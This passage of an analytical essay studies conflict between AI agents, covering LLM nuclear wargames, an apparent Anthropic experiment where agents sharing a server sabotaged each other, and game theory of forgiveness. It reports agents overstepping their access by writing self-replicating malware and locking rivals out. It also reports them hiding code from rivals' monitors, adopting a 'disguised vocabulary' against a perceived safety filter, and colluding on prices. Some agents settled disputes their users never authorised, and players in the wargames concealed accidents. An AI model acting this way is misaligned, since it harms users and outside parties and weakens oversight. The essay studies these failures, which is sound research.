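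Agents can also fail by giving too much away. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Weaker selling agents made up to 14 per cent less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. These agents needed to be firmer, and telling them to be conciliatory would probably have made their results worse.

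In other cases, the agents bargain competently but know too little about what their users want, as in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026). Employees brought in books to give away, and agents running on Claude traded the books for them after a short chat with each owner. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners' tastes. When Anthropic repeated the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Zhou and colleagues found very large effects from instructions, but they used only one model, and their instructions set the agents' goals directly.

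In a deadlock, demands stay fixed or converge too slowly, whereas in a spiral they grow. This difference shows in the sequence of offers but not in deal rates and points, which make up most of the tournament results. The driving study includes the sequence of offers, and its examples include both a spiral and a case in which one side kept conceding while the other kept asking for more. A conciliator would need to distinguish these two patterns during the talks, because another concession might end the spiral but would only lead to more demands in the other case.

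## Simulated international crises

In a simulated crisis, a language model plays the leader of a country. Each turn, it chooses an action from a list that runs from diplomacy to nuclear war. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a list an escalation ladder and each action on it a rung. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the ladder lets researchers see whether moves become harsher. But the designers also decide what a player gains by escalating, which greatly affects the results.

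### Eight countries and an escalation score

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight imaginary countries. In each simulation, a single model played every country. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

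Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which included trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 then wrote a summary of the consequences, and all the countries learned at the same time what had happened. Some simulations opened with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no incident. The researchers graded the actions by severity and used the grades to calculate an escalation score.

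All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. Escalation scores sometimes made sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear weapon. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They add that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2025 in 12 more recent models, including GPT-4o and o1.

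These arms races may have had causes other than a spiral, in which each country arms in response to the others. Eight copies of one model could arm at the same time because they reason alike, and some of the countries had instructions to change the world order, which gave them a reason to arm whatever their neighbours did. GPT-3.5's summaries could also have made the countries' actions seem more or less threatening than they were. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through adjudication among five ways such wargames can fail, since a language model decides both what a player attempts and what happens as a result.

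Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour. Other researchers have since lowered escalation in the same wargame, so the scores do not measure a fixed property of the models.

### Two nuclear powers and a ladder of 30 actions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used two players per game and replaced the written summaries with a scoring formula, which makes it easier to see how each side responded to the other. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One country, Alpha, had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other, Beta, had a much larger army.

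Payne gave each action a value, which the models could not see:

| Type of action | Options | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, ceasefire proposal, symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Return to the start line | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protest, sanctions, full-scale assault |
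| Nuclear threat or limited use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear test, tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign or strategic threat | 4 | 575 to 950 | Multiple tactical strikes, threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a signal and an action. It used the signal to declare what it intended to do, but could then act differently. Both sides moved at once, and each learned the other's signal and action only afterwards. Any action with a value of 125 or more carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew that the increase was unintended.

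Territory moved towards the side that took the harsher action, in proportion to how much harsher that action was. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

### Threats that seldom made the other side back down

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the start line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Models sometimes moved down the ladder, but only by attacking or threatening less. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon or went further in 95 per cent of the games.

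Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. After tactical nuclear use or anything harsher, the rate was 18 per cent. The latter rate is 14 per cent in an appendix, or 4 cases out of 28, and one more de-escalation would account for the difference.

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures show that threats rarely worked, but they are weaker evidence that threats provoked escalation. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of the 285 explicit conditional threats, for instance, and the other 73 per cent includes cases where they stayed at the same level as well as cases where they escalated. The figures also lack a baseline. If opponents de-escalated after a quarter of conventional attacks too, moving to the nuclear level made no difference to how often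 they de-escalated.

The models' written reasoning suggests a spiral more strongly. In one game against Gemini, Claude described "a classic security dilemma spiral", in which each side mistook the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that the two were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still chose multiple nuclear strikes, arguing that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure worked. An agent that recognises a spiral therefore may not try to end it, particularly if it believes that others will punish weakness.

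The models also attributed hostile or reckless intentions to each other, but Payne's briefings had encouraged this. Alpha's briefing described Beta's leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" risk tolerance. GPT-5.2 later assessed Gemini in almost the same words and cited the leader's profile as its source, so its suspicion need not have been a response to anything Gemini had done.

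### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents are better evidence of misperception, because the software recorded what each player had meant to do. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the player responsible to consider telling its opponent about the accident, but no player did. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". After an accident of its own, Gemini planned to take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was.

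In the repeated games, GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. Admitting that an attack was an accident might have had a similar effect here, although a player that had attacked on purpose could also claim this.

The accidents could also help show whether harsh actions provoke harsh replies. The software chose at random which actions to raise, so a researcher could compare the opponent's next move after raised and unraised actions that had the same intended harshness and accident risk. Harsher replies to the raised actions would be direct evidence that the opponent was reacting to the harshness. Payne quotes some of the replies but does not report this comparison.

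A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make actions harsher and that Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' behaviour. Payne's table shows GPT-5.2 reaching strategic nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games. Both cases were accidents, as Payne says in the text, and only Gemini ever chose that option. Accidents happened only at the nuclear level, where they made roughly one action in six harsher than the model had intended, and the opponent then had to respond to the harsher action.

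### The same crisis with different players

The three games between copies of the same model went differently. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached it on turn 1, and their game ended on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 6 but never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Their game ran for the full 40 turns.

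Payne suggests that the copies of Claude escalated quickly because each believed the other's threats, so high credibility sped up the conflict. But Payne rates the two copies of GPT-5.2 as equally credible, and they stayed near the bottom of the nuclear range. The games also used different scenarios. A comparison within one scenario, in which allies are watching to see whether each leader stands firm, is more informative:

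| Players | Harshest action (value) | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |

The setting and scoring were the same, so they cannot fully explain why some pairs escalated. The pattern also resembles Richardson's equations, in which hostility settles at a lower level if one side reacts less strongly. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have taken the action worth 575. GPT-5.2's restraint may have kept that game from escalating as far as Claude's game with Gemini, but Claude still escalated well beyond GPT-5.2 and won. Each pair played only one game, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

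### Why GPT-5.2's restraint was not GRIT

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Against Claude alone, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines. The average value of its actions rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with deadlines, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

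GPT-5.2's opponents treated its restraint as weakness. In one open-ended game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's "repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats", and Claude won. The same interpretation hurt Claude near the end of a game with a deadline. With one turn left after the current one, Claude led by 3.98 points, about one point short of outright victory, and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

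GPT-5.2 broke most of Osgood's rules, so this is weak evidence against conciliation. For example, it never gave anything up. It was restrained only in comparison with its opponents. Its average of 78 in open-ended games is close to the value of a full-scale conventional assault, although the scale is so uneven that the average is a poor guide to a typical move.

Osgood's strategy, GRIT, rules out mixing conciliation with threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats over the tournament, seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to carry them out. When its action differed from its signal, the action was more often milder than harsher. Under GRIT, a mild act fulfils a promise, whereas GPT-5.2's mild acts showed that it had been bluffing, and Claude described it as a systematic bluffer.

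GPT-5.2 also failed to retaliate in proportion when an opponent took advantage of it. At one point Claude was using tactical nuclear weapons while GPT-5.2, which had the larger arsenal, only warned that it might use its own and promised "appropriate measures" if Claude went further. This behavior is closer to the unconditional cooperation that people exploited in the laboratory than to Osgood's GRIT. A player following GRIT would have announced a small pullback, made it on schedule, and answered a nuclear strike with more than a warning.

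Such a player might still have struggled to win its opponents' trust. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the ladder, but in the nuclear range it usually acted more harshly than it had announced. Its record of keeping promises when little was at stake was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave later.

The change under deadlines resembles the last-round defections in the prisoner's dilemma. However, Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the scenario's other details. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, defeat also meant annihilation or the overthrow of the model's government, so either the deadline or the higher stakes could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

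### What the scoring and the prompts rewarded

Payne calls the complete absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for the models to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design offers a simpler explanation.

Under the territorial formula, a player could gain ground only by acting more harshly than its opponent, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A concession could never win territory, and it lost some unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Mutual restraint spared both armies and avoided accidents but earned neither side any territory. Every game also had a winner, even the 40-turn stalemate between the two copies of GPT-5.2, which went to the side that was 0.48 points ahead.

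A conciliator had almost nothing to offer an opponent that was trying to win, and in this respect the game resembled the failed disarmament talks of the 1950s more than the prisoner's dilemma.

The rules also rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold. A threat to destroy cities counted only as much as an ordinary nuclear threat, 350, until someone had used a nuclear weapon, after which it counted in full. In a game between two copies of Claude, one was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7, after nuclear strikes had taken place, it chose the threat to destroy cities, now worth 850, while its opponent chose an action worth 350, and that gap was enough to win the game.

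The scoring does not fully explain why no agent ever made a symbolic concession. Against an opponent launching an all-out conventional war, which is scored at 100, a return to the start line leaves a gap of 100 and a symbolic concession leaves a gap of 105, so the concession loses only slightly more territory.

The prompts probably account for much of the rest. In the alliance scenario, they included a warning that "backing down or appearing weak" would make allies reconsider their commitments. In the two scenarios about a rising power, the established power was told that backing down would bring challenges around the world. In the first-strike scenario, failure to attack first meant "certain destruction". The models often repeated these warnings when explaining their choices. Claude, for example, justified one escalation by writing that accepting territorial losses "would trigger cascade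 effects globally". An agent that believes these warnings has good reason not to concede, so its refusal is poor evidence of how it would act where a concession could benefit it.

### Crises with other rules

Researchers disagree about whether escalation comes from the models or from the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the training data. Models learn from a public literature on nuclear strategy that discusses threats and resolve at length but has much less on how to limit a war or accept defeat. To deter their enemies, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and they express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie add that games between models show how models behave but are weak evidence of how human leaders would act. This second criticism matters less for a study of conflict between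 AI agents, because its subject is the models' behaviour.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games. They had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the difference from Payne's results could have more than one cause. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

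Two studies of single decisions support the view that models' choices depend heavily on the game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation and asked for the tenth and final move. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch would bring immediate victory with no possibility of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version, including those where its country was already far ahead. Claude Opus 4.6, with English prompts, launched in 90 per cent of runs when its country was losing badly and in none when it was level or ahead.

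*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 76 crises, with no instruction to win and no score. Every model, including GPT-5.2, which had almost always launched in Touchent's test, recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation 58 per cent of the time.

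Payne's figures are harder to compare because he counted games rather than single decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it at least once. That is still well below 95 per cent, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the raw figures.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's tournament repeated few games under the same conditions, so some of the differences between its models could be due to this kind of variation.

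None of these single decisions can reveal a spiral, because the opponent never replies. But Touchent's method could easily be used to test whether the model reacts to the opponent's behavior. A researcher could keep the territory and the stakes the same, make the opponent's past moves friendlier in some versions than in others, and see whether the model's final move changes.

Newer models also respond strongly to how a crisis is presented. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a game about a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. It measured how often each model chose military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. Prompts that primed the models for coercion made all eight more escalatory, while prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. An operator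 who frames a dispute as a contest of strength may therefore make a model more likely to escalate before its opponent has done anything.

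## Agents with incompatible tasks on a shared system

In the simulated crises, researchers listed the possible actions and assigned each a score. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which three agents rewrote the same program in different languages, had no such list or scores. The agents could do anything their computers allowed, including giving up, writing to one another or asking a person for help.

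Each of the three agents had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software. A fourth virtual machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. The researchers told one agent to convert the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. They ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model, and all three agents in an episode were copies of the same model.

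The task was an ordinary programming job that did not mention rivals. Payne's prompts warned leaders that backing down would bring disaster, and his scoring penalised concessions, but neither can explain the escalation here. However, Anthropic did create the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights over the shared machine, which allowed them to shut each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on a personal blog, therefore describes the setup as closer to a stress test than to normal use.

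### From interference to sabotage

The agents first noticed one another as interference with their work, and every model that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the interference was deliberate. The assumption was wrong at first, because each agent was only carrying out its own instructions, but it soon became true as agents sabotaged their rivals to protect themselves.

The countermeasures then became harsher. Agents stopped each other's programs, set the attacks to repeat automatically, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software. Anthropic describes their code as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

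Anthropic quotes two plans in which an agent responded to a rival's particular methods. One copy of Opus 4.6 intended to make its program look like a rival's so that the rival's automatic monitor would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 chose names for its software that would help it escape a rival's searches. These plans are more direct evidence of a spiral than the averages in Payne's tournament.

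These quotations do not show how much of the escalation was a reaction to the other agent. An agent may turn to harsher methods simply because milder ones failed, as in the contender-defender model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and it can do so without a rival. Anthropic did not grade the attacks by harshness or count how often one followed another. A useful control would have been runs in which a software fault, rather than another agent, kept undoing the work.

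Agents can also damage a shared system without responding to one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They tried to get their jobs through by sending requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this to identical models making the same choice, and hostility played no apparent part.

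The shared machine allowed kinds of conflict that a repeated game does not. An automated attack keeps running after the agent that wrote it has decided to stop, so an agreement achieves little until somebody finds and removes the code. Some agents also disguised hostile code as another agent's. With three parties, the victim could retaliate against the wrong one, and a peace offer from the agent it wrongly blamed would look like a trick.

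### Four ways to end

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Ending | Condition | Effect on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | The winner can finish, and the others cannot |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part | The remaining agent can finish |
| Truce | All three agree on a resolution, by standing down or in another way | Depends on the terms |
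| Not settled | None of these within four hours | Each agent's work remains exposed to the others |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Each model had 120 runs, too many for chance to explain a difference that large. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, while the two older models left dozens of runs unresolved. The results do not cover Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

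Anthropic's 98 per cent includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and later reversed this. Anthropic notes that these models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and concludes that a more capable model can resort to force sooner without being better at coordination.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a study of single agents, also classifies each run by its final outcome. In some runs, however, the agent attempts the harmful action early and then refuses to go through with it. A user whose work disappears in the first hour may gain little if the agent later backs down, so researchers should record the harshest act in each run as well as the final outcome.

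The reversals are still relevant to conciliation, because an agent that lets its locked-out rivals back in gives up the chance to finish its task undisturbed. In the experiments with people, initiatives from a stronger party drew the most cooperation. But agents that have just lost a fight have little choice about the winner's terms, and they may agree as much because of the winner's power as because they trust it.

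### How the truces began

In many of the successful runs, agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in text files and commit messages, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

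Nobody had given the agents a policy of conciliation, but these steps share several features with Osgood's initiatives. The explanation of the conflict partly serves the same purpose as his opening statement of intent. The other agents can verify that hostile code has been removed, since they can inspect the same machine. Removing it is also more convincing than an apology, because it leaves the agent less protected. An agent with administrator rights can still retaliate.

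In other respects the truces do not resemble GRIT. Osgood's initiator starts small, announces each step in advance and continues for some time without a reply. Anthropic describes agents that simply cleaned up their code, and does not report which agent acted first or whether any agent removed its defences while the others were still attacking. If all three stopped at about the same time, none of them took a unilateral step.

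Osgood's plan also has no equivalent of asking a human to step in. The Cold War powers had no superior who could withdraw their conflicting orders, but a person could have resolved the agents' conflict by choosing one language. Asking takes little effort, and it gives the asking agent's rivals no advantage as long as all the agents stop work until the person answers.

Anthropic suspects that a model's success depends partly on whether it considers what the other agents are thinking and predicts how they will react. It blames the spirals of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. It also thinks that agents need the judgement to stop and defer to a person when their instructions are ambiguous, which is hard to combine with the persistence that makes them useful.

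The first part of this explanation fits an earlier result, in which GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player could make mistakes. But Anthropic's models differ from one another in many ways, and Anthropic did not vary what the agents knew. It could have told only some groups at the start that the other agents had conflicting orders, then compared how often agents fought in each group.

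Anthropic also did not run a controlled test of a conciliatory move. A researcher could script one agent to remove its hostile code and explain itself at a random time, then see whether the others relent or take over. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a truce that follows an apology is due to the apology or whether all three agents were ready to stop anyway.

This second possibility is serious because the agents were copies of one model. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies all defected at once, and they might also make peace at once. Mixed groups could do much worse. A truce needed the consent of all three agents, so a single copy of Opus 4.6 might have been enough to prevent a truce between two copies of Mythos 5. The number of parties also matters, because an agent that makes peace with one rival may still be attacked by the other.

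Mythos 5 may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. According to the system card, it considers that possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models do. In other tests, Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to reduce this suspicion, and its behaviour did not change dramatically, so suspicion is unlikely to explain most of the truces.

### Withdrawal, and a contest that favoured its proposer

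Some agents gave up rather than escalate further. When only one agent carried on, the conflict ended, but that agent got its way by persisting, which is the danger described in the deterrence model. The result gave it no reason to act differently in another dispute. Withdrawal therefore resembles the unconditional cooperation that people exploited in the laboratory. It may still be the right choice if the agent tells its user about the conflict, because it does no damage and leaves the decision to a person. If the agent stops without telling anyone, the task goes undone and the user may not find out why.

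Agents can also come to see force as the way to end a conflict. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that it could revoke the others' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. By this reasoning, a lockout does less harm than continued fighting, so an agent trying to stop the escalation may take the harshest step available.

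In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared the program's performance in each language. In one of these runs, the agent assigned to Rust reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept. It also told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

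Osgood's rules offer little protection against this. They limit what an initiator can lose while tension is falling, but the Rust agent gained its advantage through the terms of the settlement. The other two agents may have recognized this advantage, since they were copies of the same model and probably also knew that Rust programs tend to run fast. They may have preferred a contest they were likely to lose to a fight that nobody could finish.

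*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. Some loss was unavoidable, because the original backend could be replaced by a version in only one language. Its stronger objection is that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. Nobody had asked for the fastest version. A company might want Go because its other programs use it, which a speed test would not measure.

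Agreement between agents can also harm outsiders. In a pricing experiment, Anthropic gave three to eight competing sellers a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The sellers avoided a price war at their customers' expense. A researcher who measured only conflict between agents would count this as a success.

### Clashes in actual use

Anthropic says behaviour it observed in real-world deployment inspired the shared-server experiment, but it does not describe the case. The system card, published two months earlier, describes a likely candidate from the company's internal use of Mythos 5, although neither document links the two. A fault in the software that launched the agents sometimes placed several of them in the same folder. Each was working on mathematics problems, but they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many shut down the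 agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They used disguised names and decoys, and wrote background programs to remove duplicates.

Unlike the agents in the experiment, each of these agents could solve its problem without preventing the others from solving theirs, so the conflict came from the shared resources and the attacks themselves. Some agents also misidentified the attacker. They believed a safety filter was checking their reasoning for forbidden keywords and stopping their programs, so they adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A rival's apology might have little effect on an agent that blames a filter for the damage.

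Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic and observed only one such incident, for which it mentions no truce. One incident is too few to estimate how often agents fight in practice, nor can the rate be estimated from the experiment, because the researchers arranged a conflict in every run.

The best-known recent incidents between agents have mostly involved unauthorised cooperation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes OpenAI agents that used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

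Anderson sees Anthropic's turf wars as a danger of agents pursuing their goals too eagerly, and argues that developers must prevent needless conflict without encouraging collusion or making agents easy to exploit. This is difficult to do. In the tournaments, for example, the agents stopped fighting by making a deal that their users had not authorised.

A later study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users depended on a common resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. These results concern the quality of the outcome, so they are not evidence of spirals, but they show that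 agents can work against other users even when the agents' orders are less starkly opposed than in Anthropic's experiment.

The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. In the food-ordering task, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task. A similar rule might have helped on the shared server, where the agents began by assuming the worst about rivals whose instructions they did not know.

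Many agents can share a system productively when they have one goal. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe 1,000 agents that used a shared database and several layers of safety controls to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For agents with different users, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends controls that the agents cannot change, such as denying them administrator rights and halting work when they repeatedly overwrite each other's changes. It adds that a coordinator with real authority could have chosen one language before the work began. A company can impose such rules on its own machines. When agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with authority over all of them, in which case they would have to stop a conflict themselves.

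## How far a conciliatory policy can be protected from exploitation

A developer whose agent may have to make peace without outside help will want to know beforehand how much an opponent could take from it. In the experiments with people, unpunished exploitation seemed to erode cooperation, and GPT-5.2's opponents in the simulated nuclear crises took advantage of its restraint. A developer can calculate most of the risk using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier. The calculation assumes that players follow their rules exactly, which a language model agent may not do.

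### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates whenever the opponent has just cooperated, and also forgives a fixed share of defections by cooperating anyway. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the rule well known in 1992, although Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, credit Molander with discovering it earlier. Write T, R, P and S for the temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker's payoff (0). The highest safe rate of forgiveness is then the smaller of

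1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The expression on the left is for an opponent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T − R = 2 from the defection and loses R − S = 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. The opponent therefore gains on average unless the generous player retaliates at least two times in three, which limits forgiveness to 1/3. The expression on the right is for an opponent that always defects. It scores 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, so it does better than a steady cooperator only if the generous player forgives more than half the time. The overall limit on forgiveness is the smaller figure, 1/3.

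At that rate, a constant defector averages 2.33 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 points when it defects and an average of 1 when it cooperates, or 3 a round overall. If the generous player forgave half of all defections, the constant defector would earn the same 3 points a round as a cooperator, but the alternating opponent would average 3.25. A developer who tested a policy only against constant defection would therefore miss the more profitable way to exploit it.

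These figures assume a long match. If the match has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, it may end before the other side can retaliate, and the limit on forgiveness falls to about 26 per cent. If that chance is above one in three, even plain tit-for-tat fails to deter a one-off defection. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63 per cent of the defections that followed its own cooperation, and an opponent that knew this could have profited from it.

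Generous tit-for-tat also never stops forgiving, however long the opponent defects. Against a constant defector it averages 0.67 points a round, a third of a point less than mutual defection would give it, so it loses about 33 points over 100 rounds. The 1/3 limit removes the opponent's reason to exploit it, but an opponent that defects for some other reason can keep gaining from its cooperation.

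Nowak and Sigmund reached their result with a simulation, which Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe. It began with one rule close to tit-for-tat and 99 random rules, each defined by its chances of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and after the opponent defected. Rules that scored well became more common. At first the rule nearest to constant defection seemed about to take over, then the rule close to tit-for-tat spread, and much later a rule that cooperated after about a third of defections replaced all the others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that this can happen in a simpler population of three rules, from some starting mixtures but not all.

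Generous strategies succeed only under some conditions. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, note that generosity does very poorly among defectors until a less forgiving strategy has reduced their numbers. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that it wins only when there are not too many available strategies, and that otherwise defection wins. Sigmund told Discover, in *Forgiveness Math*, that he did not want to suggest generous cooperation was "the usual thing".

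### Repairing an accident

Generosity is mainly useful because it ends the retaliation echo. When one of two generous players defects by mistake, the injured player has a one in three chance of forgiving after each lopsided round and restoring cooperation, so on average two more lopsided rounds follow the mistake. If each player errs in one move out of a hundred, the pair averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

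Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from a mistaken defection without forgiving it. Each player has either good or bad standing, and cooperating gives a player good standing. Defecting gives it bad standing unless the defection was justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and the opponent was not. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the opponent is in bad standing. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates in the next round, while A cooperates and accepts the punishment. Both are then in good standing, and cooperation resumes.

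This works only if the players agree on what happened. Suppose A cooperates but B misreads the move as a defection. B retaliates, believing itself justified, and A punishes what it sees as an unprovoked attack. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points, as two tit-for-tat players do. Generous tit-for-tat still recovers, because it forgives without needing to know who was at fault.

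Boerlijst and colleagues also ran 100 simulations that began with universal defection and had a temptation payoff of 5.5. Contrite tit-for-tat or a similar strategy took over in 79 of them. The simulations included mistakes in making moves but not in reading them, which gave contrite strategies an advantage.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) recommends generous tit for tat against opponents that have not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat against those that have. An agent meeting an unknown opponent would therefore do better with generosity. It could also show contrition for errors recorded in its own log, such as a command sent to the wrong machine. In Payne's tournament, the side that had an accident knew about it, so it could have accepted one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn.

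In a long feud, contrition may never begin. *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that when each side holds to its own account of the past, each thinks the other owes it an apology. Standard models of the repeated game usually leave this problem out, because the players in them share one history.

### What makes a concession convincing

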